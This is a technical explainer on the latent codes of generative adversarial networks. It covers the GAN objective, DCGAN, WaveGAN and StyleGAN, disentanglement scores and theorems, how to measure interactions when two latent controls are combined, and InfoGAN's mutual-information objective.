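# Interpretable latent codes in GANs: which inputs control which features, and whether their effects combine predictably

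## How a GAN turns numbers into images and sounds

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new images or sounds resembling those in a training collection. It consists of two neural networks. The generator takes a list of random numbers and returns an image or a sound. The discriminator takes an image or a sound and returns an estimate of the probability that it came from the training collection. After training, only the generator is used, and each new list of numbers produces a new image or sound. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to a gang of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

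The list of numbers is the latent code, and the set of all codes a generator can take is its latent space. In the basic design, only the code varies from one output to the next, so it must determine whether a face looks old or young, though a single number in the code may not control age. Researchers who want to steer a generator look for a number, or a direction (a vector added to the code), that raises or lowers one recognisable feature. They then face the harder question of whether two such controls have the same effects together as they do alone.

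### The contest between the two networks

Training plays a game over a single quantity, V, which the discriminator D pushes up and the generator G pushes down:

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z is a random latent code, G(z) is the output the generator makes from z, and E is an average over many draws. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real examples a probability near 1, and it does not depend on the generator. The second term is high when the discriminator gives generated outputs a probability near 0. Training the generator lowers this term by moving that probability, D(G(z)), towards 1.

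The two networks train in turns. One step draws a batch of real examples and a batch of codes and slightly adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase V; the next draws new codes and adjusts the generator's weights to decrease V. Because the discriminator is a differentiable function, calculus can show how to change each pixel to raise the discriminator's score, and from there how to change each of the generator's weights. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* that a human could also judge the outputs, but a human's judgement can't be differentiated. Early in training, the outputs are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) becomes almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed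 point and a much stronger early gradient.

That resting point has a neat description. Write p(x) for the density of real data and q(x) for the density of generated data. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

and putting this back into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they match. So the generator does best when q equals p, and the discriminator then returns 1/2 everywhere. The proof assumes unlimited network capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training has neither, and it can fail by sending many different codes to the same output. This is mode collapse, which *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls the central concern with adversarial training. For anyone studying latent codes it is an especially awkward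 failure, since in the collapsed regions changing the numbers changes next to nothing.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the real-or-fake classifier with a "critic", whose score can change only at a limited rate as its input changes. Its scores provide an estimate of how much probability mass would have to move, and how far, to turn the generated distribution into the real one. This distance gives the generator a usable gradient even when real and generated data do not overlap, and makes training steadier.

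Both objectives score outputs in aggregate. Neither has a term that rewards the generator for tying one entry of z to one feature, so any readable latent space in a plain GAN is a by-product of training. The InfoGAN variant adds such a term.

### From 100 numbers to pixels and waveforms

The deep convolutional GAN, or DCGAN, is the standard example of how a generator turns a code into an image. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) fed their generator 100 numbers drawn from a uniform distribution. The interval from which training draws each number, often −1 to 1, is its training range, but the trained generator also accepts larger values. A matrix multiplication turns the 100 numbers into a 4 by 4 grid with many channels, or values at each grid position. Four convolutional layers each double the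 grid's height and width, giving 8, 16, 32 and then 64 pixels a side. Each layer expands the grid by inserting zeros, then slides small learned filters over the result. Between layers, a function called ReLU sets negative values to zero. After the last layer, another function, tanh, squeezes the values into the range of pixel intensities.

The matrix multiplication is linear, so adding directions a and b to the code shifts the product by exactly the sum of the shifts each would cause alone. ReLU breaks this additivity. If a unit's value before ReLU is −1, and a and b would each raise it by 0.6, then either change alone leaves the unit's output at zero, but both together bring it to 0.2. A deep generator contains many such units, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that their departures from additivity cancel out by the last layer.

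A GAN's output can change smoothly as its input code changes. When Radford and colleagues moved in a straight line between random codes, every image in between still looked plausibly like a bedroom, and in one series a windowless room gradually gained a giant window. They also did arithmetic with the codes of faces and got recognisable results.

Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, adapted the same design to sound. Their network, WaveGAN, also takes 100 numbers but returns a waveform, a list of amplitude values with 16,000 for each second of sound. It replaces DCGAN's 5-by-5 filters with one-dimensional filters of length 25, and each layer makes its input four times longer instead of doubling its height and width. The longer filters suit audio because repeating patterns in sound span many samples. One cycle of the musical note A at 440 hertz takes more than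 36. A 64-by-64 image holds only as many values as about a quarter of a second of this audio, so they added a fifth layer. The signal grows from 16 positions to 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and then 16,384 samples, slightly over one second.

WaveGAN's clips are long enough for a spoken word, though the words are rough. Donahue and colleagues trained it on unlabelled recordings of the digits zero to nine and asked people to name the digits it produced. The listeners agreed with an automatic classifier on 58 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. On real recordings, listeners were 95 per cent accurate. Any claim that a latent variable changes one speech sound into another relies on outputs of roughly this clarity, so it depends a good deal on who or what labels them.

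### StyleGAN's z, w and style values

In DCGAN the code enters at the bottom and every later layer works on whatever the layer before it passed on. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, rearranged this. Their generator, StyleGAN, still begins with a random vector z, of 512 numbers. An eight-layer "mapping network" converts z into a second vector w, also of 512 numbers. The network that draws the picture starts from a constant grid, identical for every image, and w acts on it from the side. At each layer a learned linear map (plus an offset) turns w into style values, a scale and a bias for every channel, and the layer applies them like this:

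new channel = scale × (old channel − its mean) / its standard deviation + bias

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation erases the strength that the previous style gave the channel. Each style therefore controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it, and different layers come to control different features. When Karras and colleagues copied the coarse-layer styles of one face into another, this transferred the pose, face shape and glasses. Copying the fine-layer styles transferred mainly the colour scheme. A separate noise input at each layer determines details such as the placement of individual hairs.

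Features can follow straighter axes in w than in z. Suppose the training photographs include men and women with short hair and women with long hair, but no long-haired men. The distribution of z is fixed in advance, and sampling from it has to yield images in the proportions of the training data. If z had one straight axis for masculinity and another for hair length, some values of z would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would penalise those images. The mapping from z to features therefore has to bend to exclude that combination, which bends the axes too. Because w need not follow any fixed distribution, its axes can stay straight while the region for long-haired men goes unused. Karras and colleagues acknowledge that w-space may contain regions that no z maps to, and that the generator draws these badly. Combining two controls that work well separately could move w into such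 a region.

The same work multiplies the difference between a face's w and the average w over many faces by a factor. A factor of zero turns every face into the same average face. A negative factor produces an "anti-face", in which viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring, hair length and gender are often flipped. Reversing the whole difference vector changes many features at once, so it doesn't provide separate control over any one of them.

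StyleGAN2, the successor, keeps a single style value per channel. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how readable each set of numbers is in a StyleGAN2 trained on faces at 1,024 pixels a side. They used two scores, disentanglement, which is high when each number captures at most one attribute, and completeness, which is high when each attribute depends on at most one number. Both have a maximum of 1.

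| Set of numbers | How many | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, the sampled vector | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| w, the intermediate vector | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style values | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Of the 9,088 style values, 6,048 act on the channels that build up the picture and 3,040 on the conversion to colour. (Some researchers also feed a different w to each of the 18 layers, an approach called W+ that uses 9,216 numbers.) For the scores in the table, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with classifiers for attributes such as smiling and grey hair, but for each attribute they kept only the 2 per cent with the highest classifier output and the 2 per cent with the lowest. The scores therefore describe only clear-cut cases and exclude ambiguous ones such as a half-smile.

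### Where GANs stand in 2026

GANs no longer lead image generation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, describe diffusion models, which remove noise from an image over many steps, and the related flow-matching models as the dominant frameworks. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, agrees and explains that GANs are still used because they need only one pass through the network and offer fine-grained control through the latent space. Their image quality is not far behind. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, reached 1.56 with a one-pass GAN on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They list 1.13 for the best diffusion model in their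 comparison, which needs 500 network evaluations per image.

The speed argument is weakening, though, because Park and colleagues got 1.19 from a one-pass generator that is not a GAN. The latent space is the more durable reason. It consists of a few hundred numbers, chosen before generation begins, that determine nearly everything about the result. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) consider it easier to interpret than a diffusion model's latent space, where clear axes for things like age or expression are harder to find. This is their interpretation of earlier work, and they did not measure it.

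### Three questions about any control

Suppose someone reports that a direction in latent space controls smiling. Three things remain open:

1. Does it change smiling only, or does the face also grow younger? The second case is entanglement.
2. Does it do so from every starting code, or only from some?
3. Does it still do so when another control is active?

Good evidence for one of these properties may not be evidence for another. The disentanglement scores above help show whether a number affects only one feature. Karras and colleagues use a separate measure for consistency across starting codes. For each of 40 attributes, they fit a flat boundary through latent space and calculate how much uncertainty about the attribute remains once they know which side of the boundary a code is on. After they discarded the half of the images that their classifiers were least sure about, the final StyleGAN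 scored 3.79 in w, compared with 10.78 in z for a traditional generator (lower is better). Neither measure involves making two changes at once.

Applying two or more latent changes together is composition, and a small formula says whether it is predictable. Let f be an attribute score, a number from a classifier, an acoustic measurement or a human judge saying how strongly a feature is present, and write f(z) for the score of the output made from code z. Adding direction a alone changes the score by f(z+a) − f(z), and adding b alone changes it by f(z+b) − f(z). If the effects add, the joint score should be the starting score plus both changes. The interaction is whatever the actual joint score has beyond that prediction:

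interaction = f(z+a+b) − f(z+a) − f(z+b) + f(z)

The formula also works with w or the style values in place of z. Regrouping its terms gives the effect of adding a to z+b, minus the effect of adding a to z. Consistency and composition are therefore closely related. If a control's effect were exactly the same size at every code, including codes already shifted by another control, it could not interact with any other control. Tests of consistency are rarely that strict, and usually just sample ordinary codes and check that the feature changes in the right direction.

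In this example with invented numbers, judges rate smiles from 0 to 10. Direction a widens the mouth, and direction b lifts the cheeks.

| Case | f(z) | f(z+a) | f(z+b) | f(z+a+b) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Effects do not add | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | +2 |
| Ceiling creates an interaction | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 (would be 11) | −1 |
| Ceiling hides an interaction | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 (would be 12) | 0 |

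In each of the first two rows, a adds 2 points and b adds 3, so the predicted score is 7. The last two rows start from a face that is already smiling, and the combined effect would go past 10, the top of the judges' scale. In the third row, the effects would have added exactly on a longer scale, but the limit makes the score fall short of the prediction. In the fourth, the combined effect is 2 points larger than predicted, but the limit hides the difference.

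The choice of score can also create or hide an interaction, even without a hard limit. A classifier typically computes an unbounded number, the logit, and then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit is 0 with neither change, 2 with either change alone and 4 with both. The interaction is zero, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which give an interaction of −0.28. Conversely, probabilities of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 add exactly, while their logits have an interaction of about +0.5. Neither scale is the correct one, so whether two controls add depends on the score as well as the generator. Wu and colleagues recorded logits as well as yes-or-no labels, so their results can be analysed on either scale. Labels alone distort the most. If two changes are each slightly too weak to flip the label but flip it together, the labels are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which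 is an interaction of 1 even if the underlying effects add perfectly.

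## What theory guarantees about latent variables

The interaction formula needs two directions to test. Rotating the latent space mixes the numbers in the code without changing the GAN objective, so the objective doesn't favor the directions given by the individual numbers, even though they are the obvious ones to try.

### A rotation that training cannot detect

Take a generator with just two latent variables, z1 and z2, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a code is

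p(z1, z2) = exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2) / 2π

which depends only on the code's distance from zero. A large sample of codes forms a round cloud, and turning a round cloud through any angle gives the same cloud.

Suppose z1 happens to control smiling and nothing else, and z2 controls age and nothing else. Turn every code by 45 degrees to get a new code u:

u1 = (z1 − z2)/√2

u2 = (z1 + z2)/√2

In terms of the new numbers, z1 = (u1 + u2)/√2 and z2 = (u2 − u1)/√2. The generator's first layer multiplies the code by a matrix of weights, W. If R is the rotation matrix, a second generator with first-layer weights WR⁻¹ and all other weights the same undoes the rotation, so it makes the same image from u that the first makes from z. Since u and z have the same distribution, the two generators produce the same faces in the same proportions. V is therefore the same for both under every discriminator, and a Wasserstein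 critic can't distinguish them either. But in the second generator, raising u1 by 1 raises z1 by 0.71 and lowers z2 by 0.71, so the face both smiles more and looks younger.

Training with plain gradient descent does not favour any particular rotation of the latent space. If the first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, a rotated set of starting weights is just as likely as the original. Every training step preserves that rotation, so all rotations are equally likely in the finished network. The popular optimiser Adam breaks this symmetry because it scales the step for each weight separately, but it has no evident tendency to align individual inputs with features such as smiling or age.

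In two dimensions, the coordinates can line up with the features by luck. They line up again after every quarter turn, apart from swaps and changes of sign, so a random angle falls within 5 degrees of a good one about one time in nine. *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) makes a similar point about variational autoencoders (VAEs), which use an encoder to compress data into a code and a decoder to rebuild the data from it. A lucky start may be enough with two latent variables, but this is far less likely with more.

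Measurements on GANs are consistent with this. *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (Ramesh, Choi and LeCun, 2018) measured which small changes to a code alter the image most. In its GANs, these directions did not line up with the coordinates, even when the code was short, but they did in β-VAEs, a type of VAE with a stronger constraint on the code. Small steps along the directions still tended to change only one or two attributes. But in a GAN trained on simple white shapes, following the strongest direction shrank a square, then turned it into a heart, then enlarged it and began to rotate it.

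The same problem affects autoencoders that, much like a GAN, match only the overall distribution of codes to a Gaussian. In *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) scored several models by how much more information the most informative latent variable carries about a factor than the second most informative one. On drawings of coloured 3D shapes, one such autoencoder scored only 0.08 along its coordinates. The same network scored 0.67 when they used labels to find a better direction for each factor, so it had separated the factors quite well, but along directions that didn't line up with the coordinates.

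### The impossibility theorem

DCGAN draws its code from a uniform distribution, so with two latent variables the cloud of codes is a square. A 45-degree turn makes it a diamond, and the simple argument fails. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem that covers this case too. Let z have two or more independent coordinates with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps m, from the set of codes to itself, with both of these properties:

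- m(z) has the same distribution as z;
- every coordinate of m(z) depends on every coordinate of z, or formally ∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

The proof builds m in four steps:

1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, which gives independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by a matrix that preserves lengths and has no zero entries, such as a 45-degree rotation.
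4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the coordinates, and it leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so step 4 restores the original distribution. For example, if the training range is −1 to 1, the coordinates of the code (0.8, 0) lie at the 90th and 50th percentiles, which correspond to Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. The rotation turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which step 4 converts to (0.64, 0.64). Changing one coordinate of the old code from 0 to 0.8 therefore changes both coordinates of the new code.

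G and a generator that first undoes m and then applies G produce identical collections of images. Any method that works from the images alone must give the same answer for both, so if its answer is disentangled for one generator, it is entangled for the other. More images do not help, because the collections are identical at any size.

The theorem allows any generator, but real ones are more limited. DCGAN's first layer, a matrix multiplication, can absorb a rotation exactly, but not the curved map that a uniform code requires. ReLU also acts on each channel separately, so rotating the channels before ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating them after it. This may partly explain why StyleGAN2's style values, which act on single channels, are more readable than its z, though the theorem doesn't settle whether it does. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled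 Representations* (2020) accepts that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution because real data have structure that the theorem ignores. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible data set without such help, or "inductive biases", from both the model and the data.

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs, using six methods on seven collections of simple images with known factors. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels. None of the networks was a GAN, but the result is a reason not to judge a method by its best run.

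### Assumptions that single out one set of coordinates

Labels are the most direct way to achieve disentanglement, and they need not cover every dimension of the code. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) shows, for one class of models, that disentanglement is largely possible even when the labels have far fewer dimensions than the code. Information about groups of latent variables can also help isolate single variables. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) calls a generator restrictive for a group if changing those latent variables changes only the matching features. Under its assumptions, a generator that is restrictive for two groups is also restrictive for their overlap, so one that is restrictive for {smile, age} and {smile, pose} is restrictive for smile alone.

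Without labels, the extra information has to come from assumptions about the generator. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that different latent variables change the output in perpendicular directions. Each latent variable has a list of derivatives, one for every pixel, and the condition is that for any two variables

(∂G/∂zᵢ) · (∂G/∂zⱼ) = 0

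at every code. They add a technical condition on how competing generators may differ. If the latent variables are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data then determine the variables up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. The variables may even depend on one another, provided that every combination of their values is possible in principle.

An ordinary GAN with a standard Gaussian code fails the condition for independent variables because all its latent variables are Gaussian. This matters because if two Gaussian variables act on the image with equal strength in fixed perpendicular directions, any rotation of the two keeps their effects perpendicular. A uniform code avoids this problem, but normal GAN training does nothing to make the effects perpendicular. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (Wei, Shi and colleagues,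 2021) therefore adds a training penalty to encourage perpendicular effects.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) rely on "causal minimality", the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. They organize concepts into levels, where a high-level concept such as "bicycle" arises from a suitable arrangement of wheels, frame and handlebars. Simplicity means few links between levels. More precisely, each lower-level concept must feed into some group of higher-level concepts that have no other source in common. The theorem also requires that the image fully reveal the concepts, that the probability densities be smooth, and that related lower-level concepts respond differently enough to a change in a higher-level one.

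Under these conditions, a model that reproduces the data with no more links than the true model must recover each concept separately, again up to order and rescaling. The proof uses text captions to identify the highest visual concepts, and then uses those concepts to identify the next level down. The data must also be varied enough, because if knights and horses always appear together, the model learns them as one concept.

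An ordinary GAN has no captions, no levels of concepts and no limit on the number of links. Kong and colleagues instead applied their ideas to two text-to-image diffusion models, using sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity with a few active features at a time. They could, for example, change a cup while removing its ice cubes. This use of two controls together is encouraging, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which covers whether concepts can be identified, not whether their effects add.

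### Why small effects add and large ones may not

Let f again be an attribute score. Write g for its slopes (the list of first derivatives) at the starting code z, and H for the matrix of second derivatives. Each off-diagonal entry of H is a mixed derivative: it gives the rate at which the slope along one latent variable changes as another one changes. For short directions a and b,

f(z+a) ≈ f(z) + g·a + ½ aᵀHa

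f(z+b) ≈ f(z) + g·b + ½ bᵀHb

f(z+a+b) ≈ f(z) + g·(a+b) + ½ (a+b)ᵀH(a+b)

The terms with g add exactly, which is why sufficiently small effects combine predictably. Putting all three lines into the interaction formula cancels everything except the cross term:

interaction ≈ aᵀHb

For larger steps on a smooth score there is an exact version:

interaction = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ aᵀH(z + sa + tb)b ds dt

This is the average of the mixed derivative over the parallelogram with corners z, z+a, z+b and z+a+b, so the derivative's value at the starting code z alone is not enough to determine it.

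The smile example from the first section, with scores of 2, 4, 5 and 9, fits the formula f = 2 + 2s + 3t + 2st, where s and t are the fractions of a and b applied. At full strength, the interaction is 2 points and the separate effects sum to 5. At half strength, the interaction is 0.5 and the separate effects sum to 2.5. At a tenth, they are 0.02 and 0.5. The interaction shrinks faster because it is proportional to the product of the two steps, while each separate effect is proportional to a single step. Reversing one of the directions also reverses the sign of the interaction in this formula.

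A ReLU has a kink at zero, where the unit switches on or off. A network made only of linear layers and ReLUs is exactly linear as long as no unit switches, so its second derivatives are zero at almost every code. Interactions between latent variables come from the kinks that a larger step crosses, so measuring mixed derivatives at a single code can miss them completely.

For a smooth generator G and a smooth scorer c, the mixed derivative splits into two parts:

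aᵀHb = (Ja)ᵀC(Jb) + (slopes of c) · D²G(a, b)

J is the matrix of the generator's first derivatives, so Ja and Jb are the changes that a and b make to the pixels. C contains the scorer's second derivatives, and D²G(a, b) is the mixed derivative of the image. Because of the first part, the choice of score can create an interaction even when the pixel changes add exactly.

Simon and colleagues require latent variables to have perpendicular effects, but the combined effect of two such variables is not necessarily the sum of their separate effects. For example, lengthening a clock hand moves its tip outwards and turning the hand moves the tip sideways, so the two effects are always perpendicular. But the same turn moves the tip twice as far on a hand twice as long. Knowing that two latent variables control separate things is therefore not enough to predict what happens when both change.

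### When a model can produce unseen combinations

If the mixed derivatives between two groups of latent variables are zero everywhere, the image must be a sum of two parts, each controlled by one group:

G(z) = G₁(z₁) + G₂(z₂)

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved this by integrating the mixed derivatives, and the converse holds as well. They call such a network an additive decoder. (The Hessian Penalty, a training method, pushes the same derivatives towards zero.)

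Lachapelle and colleagues' main theorem is about an encoder and an additive decoder that rebuild every training image perfectly. It assumes that the real process behind the images is also additive, and curved enough to meet a condition they call sufficient nonlinearity. It also assumes that the training codes form a connected region and that each part of the decoder gives different images for different inputs. Under these assumptions, the learned groups of variables match the real ones, even if the real ones are statistically dependent. The decoder is also correct for every combination of values that appeared separately in the training data, which they call Cartesian-product extrapolation.

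The curvature condition is needed because linear generators have an even worse form of the rotation problem. If G(z) = Az, any invertible matrix V gives another linear decoder, AVz, that produces the same images from different codes. Its coordinates' effects add perfectly, but each coordinate may control a meaningless mixture of features.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on images of two balls moving up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. Unlike an ordinary decoder, an additive decoder could still generate such images. On the unseen combinations, the match between learned and real positions averaged 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the ordinary one, though individual runs varied a lot. Additivity is a severe restriction because an additive decoder cannot represent one object hiding another, such as glasses covering part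 of a face.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow objects to hide one another. They replace the sum with a composition function that is known in advance:

G(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

In an image of two shapes, φ₁ and φ₂ each draw one shape, and C lays one drawing over the other. The joint effect is then predictable even though it is not a sum. The model is trained on images paired with their correct latent values. These images must include every value of each component and enough varied combinations to reveal every part of the shape underneath. Under some smoothness conditions, and if the model's component drawings are known to match the true ones at one point, a model that fits the training images perfectly is correct for all combinations.

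In their experiment, one shape stayed at a base setting while the other varied. The shape in front had two base settings so that it did not always hide the same pixels. They compared a compositional model with a single network of similar size. The scores below are R², where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average image.

| Training images | Model | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
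|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single network | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random combinations | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One shape at a base setting | Single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One shape at a base setting | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Same, with some values missing | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The single network has layers like a GAN generator's, and it could draw all the combinations when training included them. Its failure in the third row suggests that this kind of architecture doesn't combine known parts correctly by itself, even with perfect labels. In the last row, the errors appeared exactly where values were missing.

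Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, use a scale of increasingly complex interactions. At order 0, two groups of latent variables never affect the same pixel at the same code. At order 1 they may share pixels, but all mixed second derivatives between them are zero. At order 2 these derivatives may be non-zero but must be constant. The generator then has the form

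G(z) = G₁(z₁) + G₂(z₂) + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

where i runs over the first group, j over the second, and each cᵢⱼ is a fixed image. If the smile formula above held everywhere, measuring its interaction of 2 at full strength would be enough to predict an interaction of 0.5 at half strength, or any other. This is how the theorem can reach unseen combinations: a small region fixes the coefficients, and they apply everywhere.

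Brady and colleagues assume that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, while a cylinder reflected in a cube changes only the cube's appearance. They proved that, under further conditions on the derivatives and the training region, a model separates the concepts if it inverts the image-making process and limits interactions between concepts to order 0, 1 or 2. To handle new combinations, the model must obey the same limit outside the training region. Their experiments tested only the separation of objects.

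Ordinary GANs do not meet the assumptions of any of these three theorems, because training does not make the generator additive, supply a composition function or keep mixed derivatives constant. A more basic obstacle is that the training images never show both balls in the upper half. If one independent latent variable controlled only the height of the first ball, and another only that of the second, some codes would produce such images. A GAN trained perfectly on these data therefore cannot have such a pair of variables. The same obstacle keeps StyleGAN's z from having straight axes for masculinity and hair length. Combinations missing from the training data have to come from imperfect training or from codes outside the usual distribution, including unused regions of w.

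The theorems also don't cover latent values outside the training range. They apply to new combinations of values that each appeared in training. If training used values between −1 and 1 for a latent variable, the part of the generator that responds to that variable could do anything at 5.

### Applying the proofs to one trained network

The positive theorems assume an exact fit to the data, which no trained network achieves. Wiedemer and colleagues do not say how large the error on new combinations could be when the fit on familiar ones is only approximate. For images of real faces, nobody knows the true factors or composition function, so several of the assumptions cannot be checked directly.

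A network that violates an assumption may still behave well. Wiedemer and colleagues let their model give each shape a transparency value, which made their condition on training variety impossible to satisfy. That model scored 0.979 across all combinations, better than the version that met the condition. The impossibility theorem limits what anyone can infer from a collection of images, so it doesn't imply that a given GAN is entangled. A trained generator is a fixed function, and people can test it one code at a time.

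When the score is smooth, the integral formula applies directly to such a network and guarantees that the size of the interaction is at most the maximum of |aᵀHb| on the parallelogram between the four codes. Proving that this maximum is small would guarantee near-additivity for that pair of directions, starting code and score. Sampling a few points on the parallelogram only estimates the maximum. One clearly non-zero interaction disproves exact additivity, but any number of zeros doesn't prove it for untested codes.

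## Networks trained to have readable codes

Nothing in a plain GAN's training encourages a readable code, so researchers who want one can change the training. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) rewarded the generator when another network could recover part of its input from the image alone. Several later methods build on this reward, and others replace it with a direct limit on how the numbers in the code affect the image.

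### Deriving the InfoGAN objective

InfoGAN splits the generator's input into two parts. One part, z, is ordinary noise for details that nobody plans to control. The other, c, is a short latent code with a distribution fixed in advance, such as a choice among ten equally likely categories. The generator uses both to make the image G(z, c).

The split achieves nothing by itself. The discriminator receives images and never receives c, so a generator that draws every kind of digit from z alone does just as well as one that uses c to choose the digit. Chen and colleagues therefore add the mutual information between the code and the image:

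I(c; G(z, c)) = H(c) − H(c | G(z, c))

H(c), the entropy of the code, measures how uncertain c is before anyone looks at the image. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the image doesn't depend on c, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. With ten equally likely categories, the mutual information can't exceed H(c), which is log 10, or about 2.30.

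Calculating the remaining uncertainty requires P(c|x), the true probability of each code given an image x, which is intractable for a deep generator. InfoGAN uses an estimate, Q(c|x), from a further network called the Q-network. The derivation has three steps:

1. By definition, −H(c | G(z, c)) = E[log P(c|x)].
2. For any Q, E[log P(c|x)] = E[log Q(c|x)] + E[KL(P‖Q)], where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P.
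3. This divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound, L(G, Q) = E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; G(z, c)).

The bound is easy to estimate. Draw c and z, generate the image, and look up the log-probability that Q gives to the c that made it. If Q always gives the right category a probability of 0.9, the bound is log 0.9 + log 10, or about 2.20. If Q spreads its probability evenly over all ten, the bound is 0. The full objective is

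min over G and Q, max over D of V(D, G) − λL(G, Q)

where λ sets the weight of the new term. Training adjusts Q to read the code better, and adjusts G to make images from which Q can read it more easily. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation. For a category, Q returns ten probabilities. For a continuous code it returns a Gaussian, and if the variance is fixed, raising log Q simply means reducing the squared error of its estimate.

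### Digits, faces, chairs and house numbers

Chen and colleagues first tried a single ten-way code on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the images quickly reached about 2.30, the maximum. They also trained a plain GAN with a Q-network, but without training the generator to make the code readable, and the bound stayed far lower. A poor Q-network could also produce a low bound, but theirs recovered the code almost perfectly when the generator was trained to make it readable.

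They then combined a ten-way code with two continuous codes, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. Changing the category usually changed the digit. After training without labels, they matched each category to a digit, and Q then classified real digits with 5 per cent error. One continuous code controlled rotation, with low values leaning the digit left and high values leaning it right, and the other controlled width. The digits still looked sensible when either code was varied from −2 to 2, twice the training range.

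When the generator rotated or widened a digit, it also adjusted the stroke thickness and style. Chen and colleagues consider this a strength because the digits look natural, but someone who wanted to control thickness separately would call it entanglement.

On computer-rendered faces, continuous codes came to control the head's direction and elevation, the lighting and the width of the face. On chairs, a continuous code came to control rotation or width. On photographs of house numbers, one code changed the lighting and another changed the digits next to the central one. On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, ten codes with ten possible values each came to control pose, glasses, hairstyle and emotion.

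Apart from the bound and the 5 per cent error, the evidence is pictures that the researchers chose. For each face and chair control, they show the run out of five that most resembled the results of an earlier method trained with labels. They also tuned the training separately for head direction, elevation and lighting. Of the four face controls, only lighting and width came from the same network, so the pictures can't show whether turning the head and moving the light combine predictably. The same rotation code corresponded to different poses for different types of chair, so its effect depends on the type of chair.

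### A readable code can still mix features

Mutual information measures how well someone could work out the code from the image, however complicated the relation between them. In the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, raising u1 made a face smile more and look younger. Anyone who can measure both smiling and age can still calculate u1 exactly, so the rotated code carries as much information as the original. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, point out that even a fully entangled code can have infinite mutual information with the image. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem therefore applies to InfoGAN with an unrestricted Q as much as to a plain GAN.

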